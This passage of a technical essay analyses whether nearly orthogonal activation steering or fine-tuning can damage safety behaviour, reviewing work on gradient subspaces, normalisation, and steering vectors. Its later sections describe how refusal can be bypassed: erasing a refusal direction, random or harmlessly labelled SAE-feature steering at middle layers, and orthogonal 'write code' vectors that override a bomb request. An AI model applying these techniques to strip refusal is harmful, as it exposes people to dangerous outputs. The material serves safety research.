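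Outliers also affect the comparison. Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* identifies massive activations as the main cause of the apparent compression in middle layers, so including or excluding them can change the result drastically. A single dominant coordinate is enough to reduce the effective dimension to 1 in the coordinate count of *Variable-Width Transformers*. Guda's last-token measurements exclude the first token, where massive activations are common, but a delimiter at the end of a prompt could still produce them.

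Reporting the participation ratio with and without outliers would help when estimating collateral damage, because an outlier that appears on one token in a thousand can dominate the covariance but have little effect on the angle between two ordinary activations.

Models can also depend on weak directions when the participation ratio is low. Wang and colleagues had to keep the strongest 96.9 per cent of the residual stream's components to recover 99 per cent of the model's performance, measured against a model with those activations deleted. For attention outputs, they needed only 39.1 per cent. Guda intervened on the remaining low-variance directions and found that the models depended on them at every step of generation. Disturbing the strongest directions changed the output immediately, while disturbing the next strongest changed it several tokens later.

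Defenders of the randomness argument can say that a model has many more usable directions than a participation ratio of 20 suggests, so two behaviours can more easily use separate ones. But for the same reason, keeping an intervention away from the 20 strongest principal components isn't enough to make it safe.

### Does training happen in a tiny subspace?

The usual starting point for gradients is *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018), which compared the gradient in image classifiers with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. For a network that sorts images into k classes, the Hessian has about k large eigenvalues and many small ones. Early in training, the share of the gradient's squared length in the top k directions rose to nearly 1.

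Gur-Ari and colleagues trained one network to classify handwritten digits. It had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, which gave it roughly 90,000 weights, and it had ten top directions, one for each digit. Under the null model, about 0.01 per cent of the gradient would lie in the subspace those ten directions span. The subspace changed little over hundreds of steps, whereas the next ten directions did not persist. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly in this subspace.

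Later experiments contradict that suggestion. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, trained three small classifiers, one of them a transformer, until about 95 per cent of the gradient lay in the top subspace. They then projected every update onto that subspace, and the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the part of each update that lay in the subspace, training went on as well as before, even though this discarded most of the update.

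Song and colleagues trace the alignment to noise from estimating gradients on small batches. Their toy example has two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(1000x² + y²), which is steep in x and shallow in y. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.75 per cent of its squared length lies along x. Yet x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. Noise keeps pushing x slightly away from zero, each step corrects it, and progress depends on the small component along y. In the real networks, the alignment quickly vanished when they computed gradients on the full dataset, and it returned when they went back to small batches. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) explains the failure of the projected updates by stability: at typical step sizes, moving along the steep directions can leave the loss unchanged or even raise it.

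The distinction matters for collateral damage because a fine-tuned model reflects the sum of all its updates, and back-and-forth updates along steep directions largely cancel in that sum. The concentration of single gradients can therefore exaggerate how much two finished fine-tuning runs overlap, which supports the argument's defenders. But this doesn't justify the null model, because even with ten of the 90,000 directions removed, the remaining movement may not spread evenly over the others.

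One experiment suggests that learning can fit into far fewer dimensions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) ordered the directions in weight space by how strongly the final weights respond to a change in the initial ones. Training ended with a test loss not much worse than normal when it was confined to about 750 of the most responsive directions, or to about 1,000 of the least responsive, but it made no progress when confined to the large group in between. This group, which the paper calls the bulk, is not the same as the set of shallow directions in which Song and colleagues' networks learned.

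### Gradients in language models

A digit classifier has ten classes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. A subspace with one dimension per class would not be tiny for a language model, so researchers have had to measure language models separately.

Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, examined the gradients of individual weight matrices, mainly in Pythia models with 160 million and one billion weights. Between a few and about 20 directions held half of each gradient's squared size. If k directions hold half the total, the participation ratio can't exceed 4k, so here it was at most about 80. The spectrum also had a long tail with no clear cut-off, and the effective rank ranged from 89 to 358.

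Thomas then tested whether these directions are stable by splitting one batch of text in half and taking the top 128 directions from each half. The two subspaces differed noticeably, and in the 160-million-weight model only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. Two subspaces from the same moment in training differed almost as much as two from different moments, so most of the apparent movement was sampling error. Averaging more gradients did not fix this. If the tail were pure noise, it would have shrunk in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of gradients, but it shrank only with the fourth root, which indicates that much of it is real signal.

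These results support the critics on the leading directions. There are few of them, they are reproducible, and two gradients can overlap strongly in them. The results also show why "the gradient has rank 100" is a poor description. If a researcher protects the top 128 directions from one batch, most of them are directions that another batch would not have produced.

The measured rank often depends on the sample. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that 96 to 107 directions account for 95 per cent of the gradient variance in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The measured rank could not have exceeded 200 because the sample contained only 200 text prefixes, and the leading 128-dimensional subspace differed between halves of the sample. The paper presents these numbers only as descriptions of the sample. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) studied the gradient with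 respect to the scores a model assigns to every possible next token. For Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 components reproduced 70 per cent of this gradient, but reproducing 99.9 per cent took more components as the batch grew, up to 30,000 with 500,000 tokens.

The same caution applies to the steep eigenvalue drop that Springer and colleagues found in the Fisher matrix. They computed gradients on 100 safe responses from the BeaverTails safety dataset. For each weight matrix, they compressed these gradients to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection and built a Fisher matrix from the result. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 had to be zero regardless of the model.

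The slope within the first hundred eigenvalues is more informative. A hundred isotropic gradients of equal length would give nearly equal eigenvalues, with the largest less than twice the smallest. A much steeper slope is evidence of concentration, though very unequal gradient lengths could also produce one. The experiment is consistent with a small safety-sensitive subspace, but the zeros after the hundredth eigenvalue don't show that the subspace has fewer than 100 dimensions.

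Springer and colleagues tested for overlap as well as rank, as the defenders' reply requires. They fine-tuned two small models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔwᵀFΔw, where Δw is the compressed weight change and F is the compressed Fisher matrix. When they trained all the weights, datasets of bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored much like openly harmful data, and ordinary datasets scored substantially lower. The score did not pick out one set of 100 instruction examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. It also did not track harm clearly when they trained with LoRA, which restricts the update to low-rank matrices.

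This is better evidence against the null model than any eigenvalue plot, but the score grows with the square of the update's length. A dataset can therefore score high because it moves the weights further, even if the update points no more towards the sensitive directions. Dividing by the squared length of the update and by the trace of F would isolate the effect of direction. The random projection also limits precision. Two perpendicular vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016 after being compressed to 4,096 dimensions, so the method can't reliably detect a single overlap smaller than that, and the null model predicts far smaller overlaps for a full weight matrix.

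### Random vectors with the right covariance

A researcher who wants a fairer baseline can use covariance-matched random vectors, which have the same covariance as real activations but are otherwise random. To generate one, the researcher records many activations, estimates their covariance Σ, draws a vector z of independent standard normal numbers and computes Σ^½z, where Σ^½ is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. These vectors vary most along the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

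Against a fixed protected direction w of length one, such a vector has a typical squared cosine of about

wᵀΣw / Tr(Σ)

which is simply the share of the activations' variance that lies along w. If a refusal direction held 1 per cent of the variance, the typical cosine would be 0.1, six times the null model's figure for 4,096 dimensions. If it held one part in 100,000, the typical cosine would be 0.003, five times *less* than the null model predicts. The participation ratio gives the figure when both vectors follow the covariance, and it can mislead when the protected direction is an unusually quiet one. Guda's results suggest that this happens, since the direction of the predicted token lay, on average, 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance in the instruction-tuned models.

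Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added vectors of increasing length to the residual stream at the sixth layer of the smallest GPT-2 and measured, over about two million tokens, how much the next-token probabilities changed. Differences between two covariance-matched random vectors changed the probabilities more than isotropic random vectors of the same length did. Isotropic noise controls therefore make a model look more robust than it is to the kind of changes its own activations undergo.

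In earlier work, Heimersheim and a colleague moved each activation towards a randomly generated one. This subtracts part of the original activation, so some of the effect came from erasing what was already there. Lee and Heimersheim avoided this in their baseline by using the difference between two vectors unrelated to the original. Differences between two real activations then had nearly the same effect as differences between two randomly generated ones with matching covariance, so in this setting the covariance accounted for most of what distinguished real differences from noise.

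The covariance-matched baseline also changed an earlier conclusion about sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions, with some error. Researchers had called these errors pathological because they disturbed GPT-2 far more than isotropic noise of the same length. The errors were roughly as disruptive as covariance-matched vectors, though the match varied from layer to layer. The feature directions all had more effect than isotropic noise, but some types had less effect than covariance-matched vectors.

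A normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations does not reproduce the clusters they probably form. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder features and matched some of their statistical and geometric properties. These resembled real activations more closely than simple mixtures of features did, but they did not sit on plateaus, where a small change hardly affects the output, as real activations do.

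Neither kind of random baseline accounts for a direction that matters for a specific reason. Oskin rotated the vectors that attention passes between tokens in his small models. A 10-degree rotation towards the output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When Oskin stopped attention from mixing the tokens, the ratio for the same rotations fell to 1.05. The damage depended on what the network did next with the rotated vectors, which their covariance does not describe.

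## The case that nearly orthogonal changes can still do harm

Even if the defenders are right that the cosine between a steering vector and a refusal direction is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, we can't predict from that alone how much refusal will change. The effect also depends on how long the steering vector is, what the network's normalisation does with the added length, how many directions the vector touches and how sharply the protected loss curves.

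### A small shift against a small spread

In the first worked example, a steering vector of length 10 typically shifted a probe's output by 0.16. Whether that is small depends on how much the output normally varies. Suppose that activations, after subtracting their mean, are isotropic and have a typical length R. Their squared length R² then divides equally among d directions, so the standard deviation along each direction is R/√d. With R = 20 and d = 4,096, the probe's output has a standard deviation of 20/64, or 0.31, so the typical shift is half a standard deviation.

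More generally, if the steering vector has length cR and a random direction, its typical component along a fixed direction is cR/√d, so

shift / spread = (cR/√d) / (R/√d) = c

Adding a random vector half as long as the centred activations typically shifts them by half a standard deviation along any given direction, whether the space has 100 dimensions or 100,000. Suppose a probe's threshold lies one standard deviation from the mean of each of two bell-shaped classes. A shift of that size raises the error rate on one class from 16 to 31 per cent and lowers it on the other from 16 to 7 per cent.

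The result also holds for covariance-matched random vectors. Along any unit direction w, the vector cΣ^½z has variance c²wᵀΣw and the activations have variance wᵀΣw, so the ratio of their standard deviations is again c.

When an isotropic vector is added to anisotropic activations, the typical shift along a direction with a share q of the total variance is c/√(qd) standard deviations. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.16c for a direction with 1 per cent of the variance and 4.9c for one with 0.001 per cent. Isotropic noise can therefore push activations far outside their normal range along low-variance directions. The effect on the model's predictions may still be small, since Lee and Heimersheim found that isotropic vectors changed GPT-2's predictions less than covariance-matched vectors of the same length.

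Steering vectors are often long enough for this to matter. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) describes steering strength by a concept score, the cosine between the steered activation and the steering direction. If an activation of length r starts orthogonal to that direction, reaching a score of t takes a vector of length rt/√(1 − t²). The paper tests scores from 0.1 to 0.7, which correspond to lengths from 0.1r to 0.98r. c can be higher than these multiples of r, because r includes the activations' mean and R does not. If the mean accounts for half the squared length, a vector of length 0.98r has a c of about 1.4.

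Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show how much the length of an orthogonal change matters in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They steered two models towards five traits, such as formality, and then added a random vector orthogonal to the steering vector. When the added vector had length one, the trait scores hardly changed, with an average difference of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations.

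In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath added an orthogonal vector of the same length as the steering vector and compared the models' logits, the scores for each possible next token. They report that this addition moved the logits 54 to 105 per cent as far as the steering vector had. They still find this reassuring, because replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further. But replacing a vector with an orthogonal one of equal length is a change √2 times as long as adding the orthogonal one. If the logits responded only to the length of the change, the effect of adding divided by the effect of replacing would be 1/√2, or 0.71. The measured ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. Some of the movement may be harmless, since adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability.

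Defenders can fairly point out that a shift of c standard deviations isn't necessarily damage. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on 72 prompt variants that a model had failed. Moving the activations halfway towards those of the clean prompt rescued 51 per cent of the answers. Random changes of the same length, orthogonal to the correction, rescued under 2 per cent. They also left the average margin in favour of the right answer almost unchanged, but that is weaker evidence because positive and negative effects cancel in an average.

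*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) similarly found that models could often locate an injected concept vector, while random vectors of the same length triggered no more reports than no injection. Many large displacements evidently have little effect on models, but the reason must lie in how the network responds to them, since the calculation does not depend on the dimension.

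### Normalisation shrinks what was already there

In most current language models, each attention or feed-forward part reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. The usual method is root-mean-square normalisation, or RMSNorm, which *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

RMSNorm(x) = s ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

Here s is a learned scale for each coordinate, ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling x leaves the result practically unchanged, so the result depends almost entirely on the proportions between x's coordinates.

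If an intervention adds a vector orthogonal to the activation x and 0.75 times as long, the new length is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times the old one, by Pythagoras. RMSNorm divides by this larger length, so every component of x shrinks to 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the size it would otherwise have had. A refusal signal that would have reached a later layer at strength 10 now reaches it at strength 8, even if the added vector has no component along the refusal direction.

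For an addition k times as long as the activation, the factor is 1/√(1 + k²). The loss is 0.5 per cent at k = 0.1 but 29 per cent at k = 1. High dimension does not prevent this loss, and it makes the calculation more reliable, because a random vector is then almost exactly orthogonal to the activation. A value of k = 0.75 corresponds to a concept score of 0.6, which is within the range that Aparin and Gaintseva tested.

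Some dilution is normal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the residual stream as a sum of orthogonal outputs of equal size, one from each earlier attention or feed-forward part. On that assumption, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of outputs, and each output's share after normalisation shrinks accordingly. Going from 16 outputs to 25 reduces each earlier output's share to 0.8 of what it was, the same reduction the steering vector causes. But training has adapted the later layers to the ordinary dilution, not to a sudden additional one.

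If the shrinkage only affected the final logits, it would make the model less confident without changing which token it ranks first. Earlier in the network, it can also change how much attention each token gets. An attention score is usually the dot product of two vectors, each computed from a normalised activation. If the original content in each vector shrinks to 80% of its size, its contribution to the score shrinks to 64%. A gap of 5 between two scores then becomes 3.2, and the ratio of the attention weights falls from about 148 to 25. The steering vector also changes the scores directly.

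Some neurons in language models already act through this channel. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last feed-forward layer that write strongly into directions the output matrix almost ignores, so they should do very little if only that matrix mattered. In GPT-2, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the final normalisation adjust and once holding its denominator fixed. For six such neurons, the effect on the loss was much smaller with the denominator fixed, so most of their influence came through rescaling. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the denominator made no significant difference, which suggests that the channel matters mainly for unusually large contributions.

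*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation. LayerNorm is a normalisation that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. In versions of GPT-2 without it, ablating the same kind of neuron had almost no effect on the loss. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) provides evidence from outside language models. It found that amplifying one very large coordinate of a token in a video model weakened what the following layers wrote for that token, and erasing the coordinate strengthened it.

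Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models and found that restoring the activation's original length after steering often made the problem worse at high strength. With the concept score fixed at 0.7, letting the activation grow by 20 per cent instead of restoring its length cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of roughly 1.8, with little change in the steered behaviour.

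The next RMSNorm would remove any difference in length, so the benefit probably arises later in the network. Restoring the length shrinks the old content in the stream itself to about 0.71 of its size, and later layers add their outputs to this weakened content. Aparin and Gaintseva offer a related explanation, that a longer activation can hold more information besides the steered concept.

They also held both the length and the concept score fixed and turned the rest of the activation towards a direction orthogonal to both the concept and the original content. Perplexity rose in almost every case. Random directions did the least harm, and principal components did the most. Turning the activation also erases some of its original content, so the test doesn't isolate the harm done by the new direction. But the damage could not have come from a change in length or in the steered concept.

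### Many small overlaps

A typical cosine of 0.016 is the overlap with one protected direction, but a model may have many directions worth protecting. For N independent random directions in d dimensions, the squared cosines add up to N/d on average. With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, that average is 244. The total can exceed 1 because the directions overlap with one another.

If the harm to each feature grows with the square of its shift, and all features matter equally, the total harm is proportional to N/d, the number of features per dimension. Adding dimensions therefore reduces the total only if the number of features grows proportionally less. If the ratio stays at 21, as in the synthetic superposition benchmark mentioned earlier, the total harm is the same at any model width.

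Among a million random directions at d = 4,096, the largest cosine is about 0.08, five times the typical value. This is because the cosines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and about one draw in a million lies more than 4.9 standard deviations from zero. About 1,400 of the directions have a cosine above 0.05 in absolute value. A steering vector with c = 0.5 would shift the worst-affected direction by about 2.5 standard deviations. The largest cosine grows slowly with the number of directions, though, and would reach only about 0.1 with a billion.

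On any input most features are inactive, so much of the overlap may fall on features that the model isn't using. If the network can suppress these faint signals, the N/d total overstates the damage. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such suppression in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. In six models they rotated early activations towards chosen directions, keeping the length constant, and measured how far they could rotate them before activations near the end of the network changed markedly. Small rotations had almost no effect.

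They describe the response as a function of the sum

w₁|f₁·v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·v|ᵖ + …

where v is the change, each f is a feature direction of length one and each w is a sensitivity. With p = 2, a hundred small overlaps count as much as one large overlap with the same total square. A higher p discounts the small ones. They measured a median p of 2.3 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as male against female subjects, and about 2 for random directions and principal components.

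Raising p from 2 to 2.3 cuts the summed contribution of random overlaps to about a third, and raising it from 2 to 3 cuts the sum to about a fortieth. These figures assume equal sensitivities, d = 4,096, and a contribution of 1 from full alignment with one feature, whatever the value of p. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found p between 3 and 3.4 in a toy network whose true features they knew, and they expect that imperfect feature directions make the figure for real models too low. The suppression of random overlaps may therefore be anywhere from modest to strong.

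### Curvature

The linear estimate of damage uses only the gradient of the protected loss. A more accurate estimate adds a term for curvature:

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Suppose a change Δ is made to the weights θ, and the protected loss L has gradient g and Hessian H at θ. In the second-order Taylor expansion of L(θ + Δ), making Δ orthogonal to g removes the first-order term gᵀΔ but does not remove the second-order term ½ΔᵀHΔ. For a step of length η along a unit vector u, this second-order term equals ½η²uᵀHu.

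If a protected loss with two weights is L = x + 50y², its gradient at the origin points along x, so a step along y is orthogonal to it. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along y but only 0.1 along x. A step of 0.01 raises it by 0.005 along y and 0.01 along x. The two increases are equal at a step of 0.02, so orthogonality to the gradient limits the increase in loss for short steps but not for long ones.

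Springer and colleagues' theorem starts near a minimum of the protected loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so a change being orthogonal to the gradient is almost no evidence that it is safe.

For a random step, the linear term is typically about η‖g‖/√d in size and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The quadratic term averages η²Tr(H)/(2d), which is positive whenever the total curvature is. Across 100 independent random steps, the linear effects partly cancel and typically add up to ten times the effect of one step, while the quadratic effects add up to 100 times. The gradient also changes to about g + HΔ, so a projection computed at the start of fine-tuning can become outdated.

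The same expansion applies to activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that if a direction has no effect on the linearised network's output, adding it to a steering vector changes the full network's output only by an error that grows with the square of the steering strength. They report that this error was negligible at the strengths they used.

The flat regions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe show that an expansion can either overestimate or underestimate damage. Close to a real activation, the response is nearly flat, so damage is smaller than one might fear. Beyond the edge of the flat region, the response rises sharply, which could not be predicted from the curvature near the activation.

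Two directions can also interact through later layers. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found exactly orthogonal refusal directions, yet removing one from the activations weakened the other in later layers. They conclude that orthogonality alone does not make two directions independent.

### More than 800 orthogonal ways to write code

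The blog post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) may give the clearest example of orthogonal vectors with the same effect. Jacob G-W studied Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 coordinates. Adding a vector of length 7 at layer 8 made the model answer in Python even when asked how to build a bomb. Jacob G-W then trained a new vector, orthogonal to the first, to produce the same average activations at layer 16. Repeating this, with each vector orthogonal to all earlier ones, gave 1,558 vectors before their lengths began to fall to zero.

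The vectors made the model write code fairly reliably until somewhere in the late 800s. After about the 1,032nd, most produced either refusals or jailbroken answers to the question. The 500th vector had a cosine of zero with the original, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that it could not make the model write code. However, these vectors came from a deliberate search, so they show that orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, but not what a random vector usually does.

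A simple linear explanation is that there is one true "code" direction w and that every vector has a small component along it. Bessel's inequality limits how large these components can be. For mutually orthogonal unit vectors u₁ to uₘ and any unit vector w,

(u₁·w)² + (u₂·w)² + … + (uₘ·w)² ≤ 1

because each term is the share of w's squared length that lies along one of the vectors, and the shares can't exceed the whole. If every cosine is at least δ, then mδ² ≤ 1, so m is at most 1/δ². A cosine of 0.3 allows only 11 vectors. For 800 vectors, δ can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035.

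That is only 1.6 times the typical cosine between random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. About one random direction in 18 has a cosine above 0.035 with w. If a component of that size were enough to make the model write code, roughly one in 18 random vectors of the same length should also make it write code, which would be easy to test.

The readers who discussed the post at first got this wrong. One commenter suggested that a huge number of orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of 0.3 with w. Another replied with a bound for vectors that are only nearly orthogonal. Suppose each vector has a cosine of at least δ with w, so that it lies in a cap of the sphere around w, and suppose no two have a cosine above ε, where ε is less than δ². The number of vectors is largest when all of them lie on the edge of the cap. Each then equals δw + √(1 − δ²)·uᵢ, where uᵢ is a unit vector orthogonal to w,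 and the limit on their cosines requires

uᵢ·uⱼ ≤ −(δ² − ε)/(1 − δ²)

So the uᵢ must all point away from one another, and only a few vectors can do that at once. The squared length of their sum can't be negative, which gives

m ≤ (1 − δ²)/(δ² − ε) + 1

The version in the comments had an extra factor of 2 in the first term, because the proof counted each pair of vectors once when it appears twice in the squared sum. For δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, correcting this lowers the limit from 23 to 12. With ε = 0, the corrected formula reduces to 1/δ², as it should. Because of the same error, the thread's figure for the largest possible cosine for 800 vectors was 0.05 instead of 0.035.

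The condition that ε is less than δ² matters because once ε exceeds δ², the number of vectors can again grow exponentially with the dimension. Steering vectors with pairwise cosines of up to 0.1 look nearly orthogonal, but a vast number of them could all have a cosine of 0.3 with the same refusal direction.

After this correction, the first commenter narrowed the claim to inner products, which depend on length as well as direction. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along w, the same as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. This fits the experiment, because the later vectors had lengths of around 20, and those that Jacob G-W scaled down to 7 no longer produced code.

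Averaging the vectors was another way to test whether they share a component along w. If they do, their average keeps that component while the rest partly cancels, so the average should still produce code. Instead, the average of the first 20 produced a refusal, and the average of the first three produced a jailbroken answer. A commenter pointed out that the average of n orthogonal vectors of length a has length only a/√n. For 20 vectors of length 20, that is about 4.5, shorter than the length at which single vectors had already failed. Scaling the average up by √n did produce code. The results for the other behaviours were less consistent.

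This is weaker support for the linear explanation than several people in the thread thought. If the effect were purely linear, the *unscaled* average should also have worked, because its component along w is the average of the individual components, each of which was large enough. So something nonlinear must also be involved.

Another commenter argued that this is unsurprising because the layers between 8 and 16 are nonlinear and can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly parallel outputs. The commenter found that the different coding vectors produced very similar activations at layer 16, while randomly initialised vectors did not. But Jacob G-W had trained the coding vectors to produce matching activations at that layer, and a linear map can also send orthogonal inputs to parallel outputs, so we can't tell from the similarity which explanation is right.

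Jacob G-W suggested two other possibilities, with little confidence in either. The model might store common features, such as code, redundantly in many orthogonal directions. Code at first seemed to have more such vectors than rarer behaviours, like answering as an alien species, which supported this idea, but a later comment reported about 800 vectors for the rarer behaviours too. Alternatively, the vectors might be adversarial, pushing the activations to values that ordinary text never produces. Their great length fits this idea, though they also worked across different prompts.

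An effect that grows with the square of a vector's length would fit the averaging results better than a linear one. If the 800 vectors span a subspace where this holds, the unscaled average of 20 vectors would have a twentieth of the full effect, a single vector cut from length 20 to 7 would have about 12 per cent, and the rescaled average would have all of it. But a random vector of length 20 would have 39 per cent of its squared length in that subspace, so at length 32 it should also produce code. Reversing the sign of a coding vector would be another test, since a linear effect would reverse and a purely quadratic one would stay the same.

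## Does steering in random or unrelated directions leave refusal intact?

Refusal is a good test of the randomness argument because researchers can find a direction that largely controls it and count how often models fail to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

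The refusal direction is the mean activation at the last token of harmful prompts minus the same mean for harmless prompts. Researchers compute a candidate for each layer and keep the one whose removal reduces refusal most without changing answers to harmless prompts much. In 4,096 dimensions, a random steering vector typically has only 1/64 of its length along this direction, so under the null model, random steering should leave refusal almost unchanged.

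### A thousand random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this on models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion weights. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories of harm. Without steering, the models complied with none of them. With steering, each activation x became

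x + cμv

where v is a random vector of length one, μ is the average activation length at that layer, and c sets the strength. They added the vector at every token of the request and the answer, except for special tokens.

A separate model, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers. It was told to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, so that a model that broke down did not count as complying. People then checked 100 answers that the judge had called harmful, one for each request, and disagreed with six. This check measures false alarms but not how many harmful answers the judge missed. It also confirms that Llama-3.1-8B complied with at least 94 of the 100 requests under at least one random vector.

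Korznikov and colleagues first varied the steering strength c and the layer, using a single request about making a bomb. Falcon3-7B complied most often at c = 0.75, under 3 per cent of the vectors, and stronger steering made its answers incoherent. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance reached 18 per cent at c = 2. Steering Llama's middle layers caused the most compliance, with a peak at layer 16 of 32, and steering late layers caused far less.

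The main test used 1,000 random vectors to steer the middle layer, at strength c = 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. These strengths were chosen because the models still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Llama's accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. Averaged over all vectors and harmful requests, Llama complied 4.6 per cent of the time and Qwen 3.8 per cent. Llama's rate was 13 per cent for fraud and deception, but only 0.1 per cent for both sexual content and economic harm.

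The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gave a range of 2 to 27 per cent for random steering. The February 2026 revision lowered it to 1 to 13 per cent, so the larger figures that still circulate are out of date. The rate depends heavily on the steering strength and the request, not only on the model.

In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors broke refusal on at least five requests, and in Qwen 313 did. The average rates alone would produce counts of about this size, so the counts are not evidence that a third of all directions are especially dangerous. If every vector had Llama's average 4.6 per cent chance of breaking refusal on each request, about 490 in 1,000 would break it on five or more. At Qwen's 3.8 per cent, about 330 would. Many vectors therefore each do a little harm, though in Llama some do more than others.

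These interventions were strong. At c = 0.75, normalisation alone shrinks any refusal signal to about 0.8 of its usual size. But uniform random vectors may be a milder test than other vectors of the same length, since covariance-matched ones disturbed GPT-2 more.

### Features with harmless labels

Nobody deploys a random steering vector on purpose, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder. To rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, the autoencoder computes the strengths of many more features than the activation has coordinates, sets all but the k strongest to zero, and rebuilds the activation from the rest:

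z = TopK(Wₑᵀx),  x̂ = W_d z

Here z lists the feature strengths, and Wₑ and W_d are learned matrices. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in activation space. Many features correspond to a concept a person can name, such as Python programming, because only a few features are active at a time. Adding such a feature's column to the activations pushes the model towards that concept.

On the bomb request, these features broke Llama's refusal 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors at the same layer and strength. Across all 100 requests, 1,000 features broke refusal 4.6 per cent of the time on average, the same as random vectors. But the features were applied at layer 19 and the random vectors at the middle layer, where Llama is more vulnerable, so the equal averages do not show that the two are equally harmful.

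Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request. The number that broke refusal on at least five is less clear, because the revision's text gives 353 and a figure caption gives 668. The smaller number is more plausible. If 668 features broke refusal on five or more requests and 183 on none, only 149 would be left for one to four, which would be strange when the average is about 4.6 requests per feature.

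Of the features tested, 183 caused no failures. If all features were equally harmful, at most about nine in 1,000 would get through 100 requests without a failure, so features differ a great deal in how much they weaken refusal. Their labels don't indicate which ones are harmful. The most harmful feature caused failures on 35 requests, and its label concerned modal verbs that express possibility. Another of the worst was labeled "brand identity", and a developer might use it to adjust writing style. The "brand identity" feature also weakened refusal in a public steering service at the default settings.

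### Is overlap with the refusal direction to blame?

Korznikov and colleagues reject the explanation that these vectors do harm because they happen to point against the refusal direction. The 30 features that broke refusal on the most requests had an average cosine with that direction of 0.027, with a spread of 0.021, which they consider negligible. If they are right, a developer can't screen out the dangerous vectors by measuring this cosine.

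These cosines should be compared with the values expected by chance, not with zero. The seven individually listed features have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.015, almost exactly the 0.016 expected of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The average over all 30 features is above chance, since random cosines average zero when signed and about 0.012 in absolute value. The overlap is still small, about 2 per cent of the activation's length at c = 0.75. A more informative test would compare these 30 features with the 183 that broke nothing, and would include the random vectors.

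One of the co-authors has also argued from the geometry of random vectors that chance overlap with the refusal direction cannot explain the failures. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of landing near the refusal direction, yet 387 of 1,000 random vectors broke refusal on at least five requests. This rules out close alignment as the explanation, but refusal might fail without it. Half of all random vectors point at least slightly against the refusal direction, and a slight push may be enough when the model only just refuses a request. The other half strengthen refusal, but they cannot offset the failures in the count, because the unsteered model already refuses every request.

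The co-author's second argument is stronger. If only the component along one direction mattered, all vectors would have a single ranking from most to least harmful, and any vector that broke refusal on a hard request would break it on every easier one. But a vector that succeeded in one category of harm was hardly more likely than average to succeed in another. Korznikov and colleagues found only a weak tendency for features that broke hard categories to break easier ones. Poor transfer is not a general property of steering, however. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that this result differs from those of other studies, in which vectors from one narrow task caused harm across many domains.

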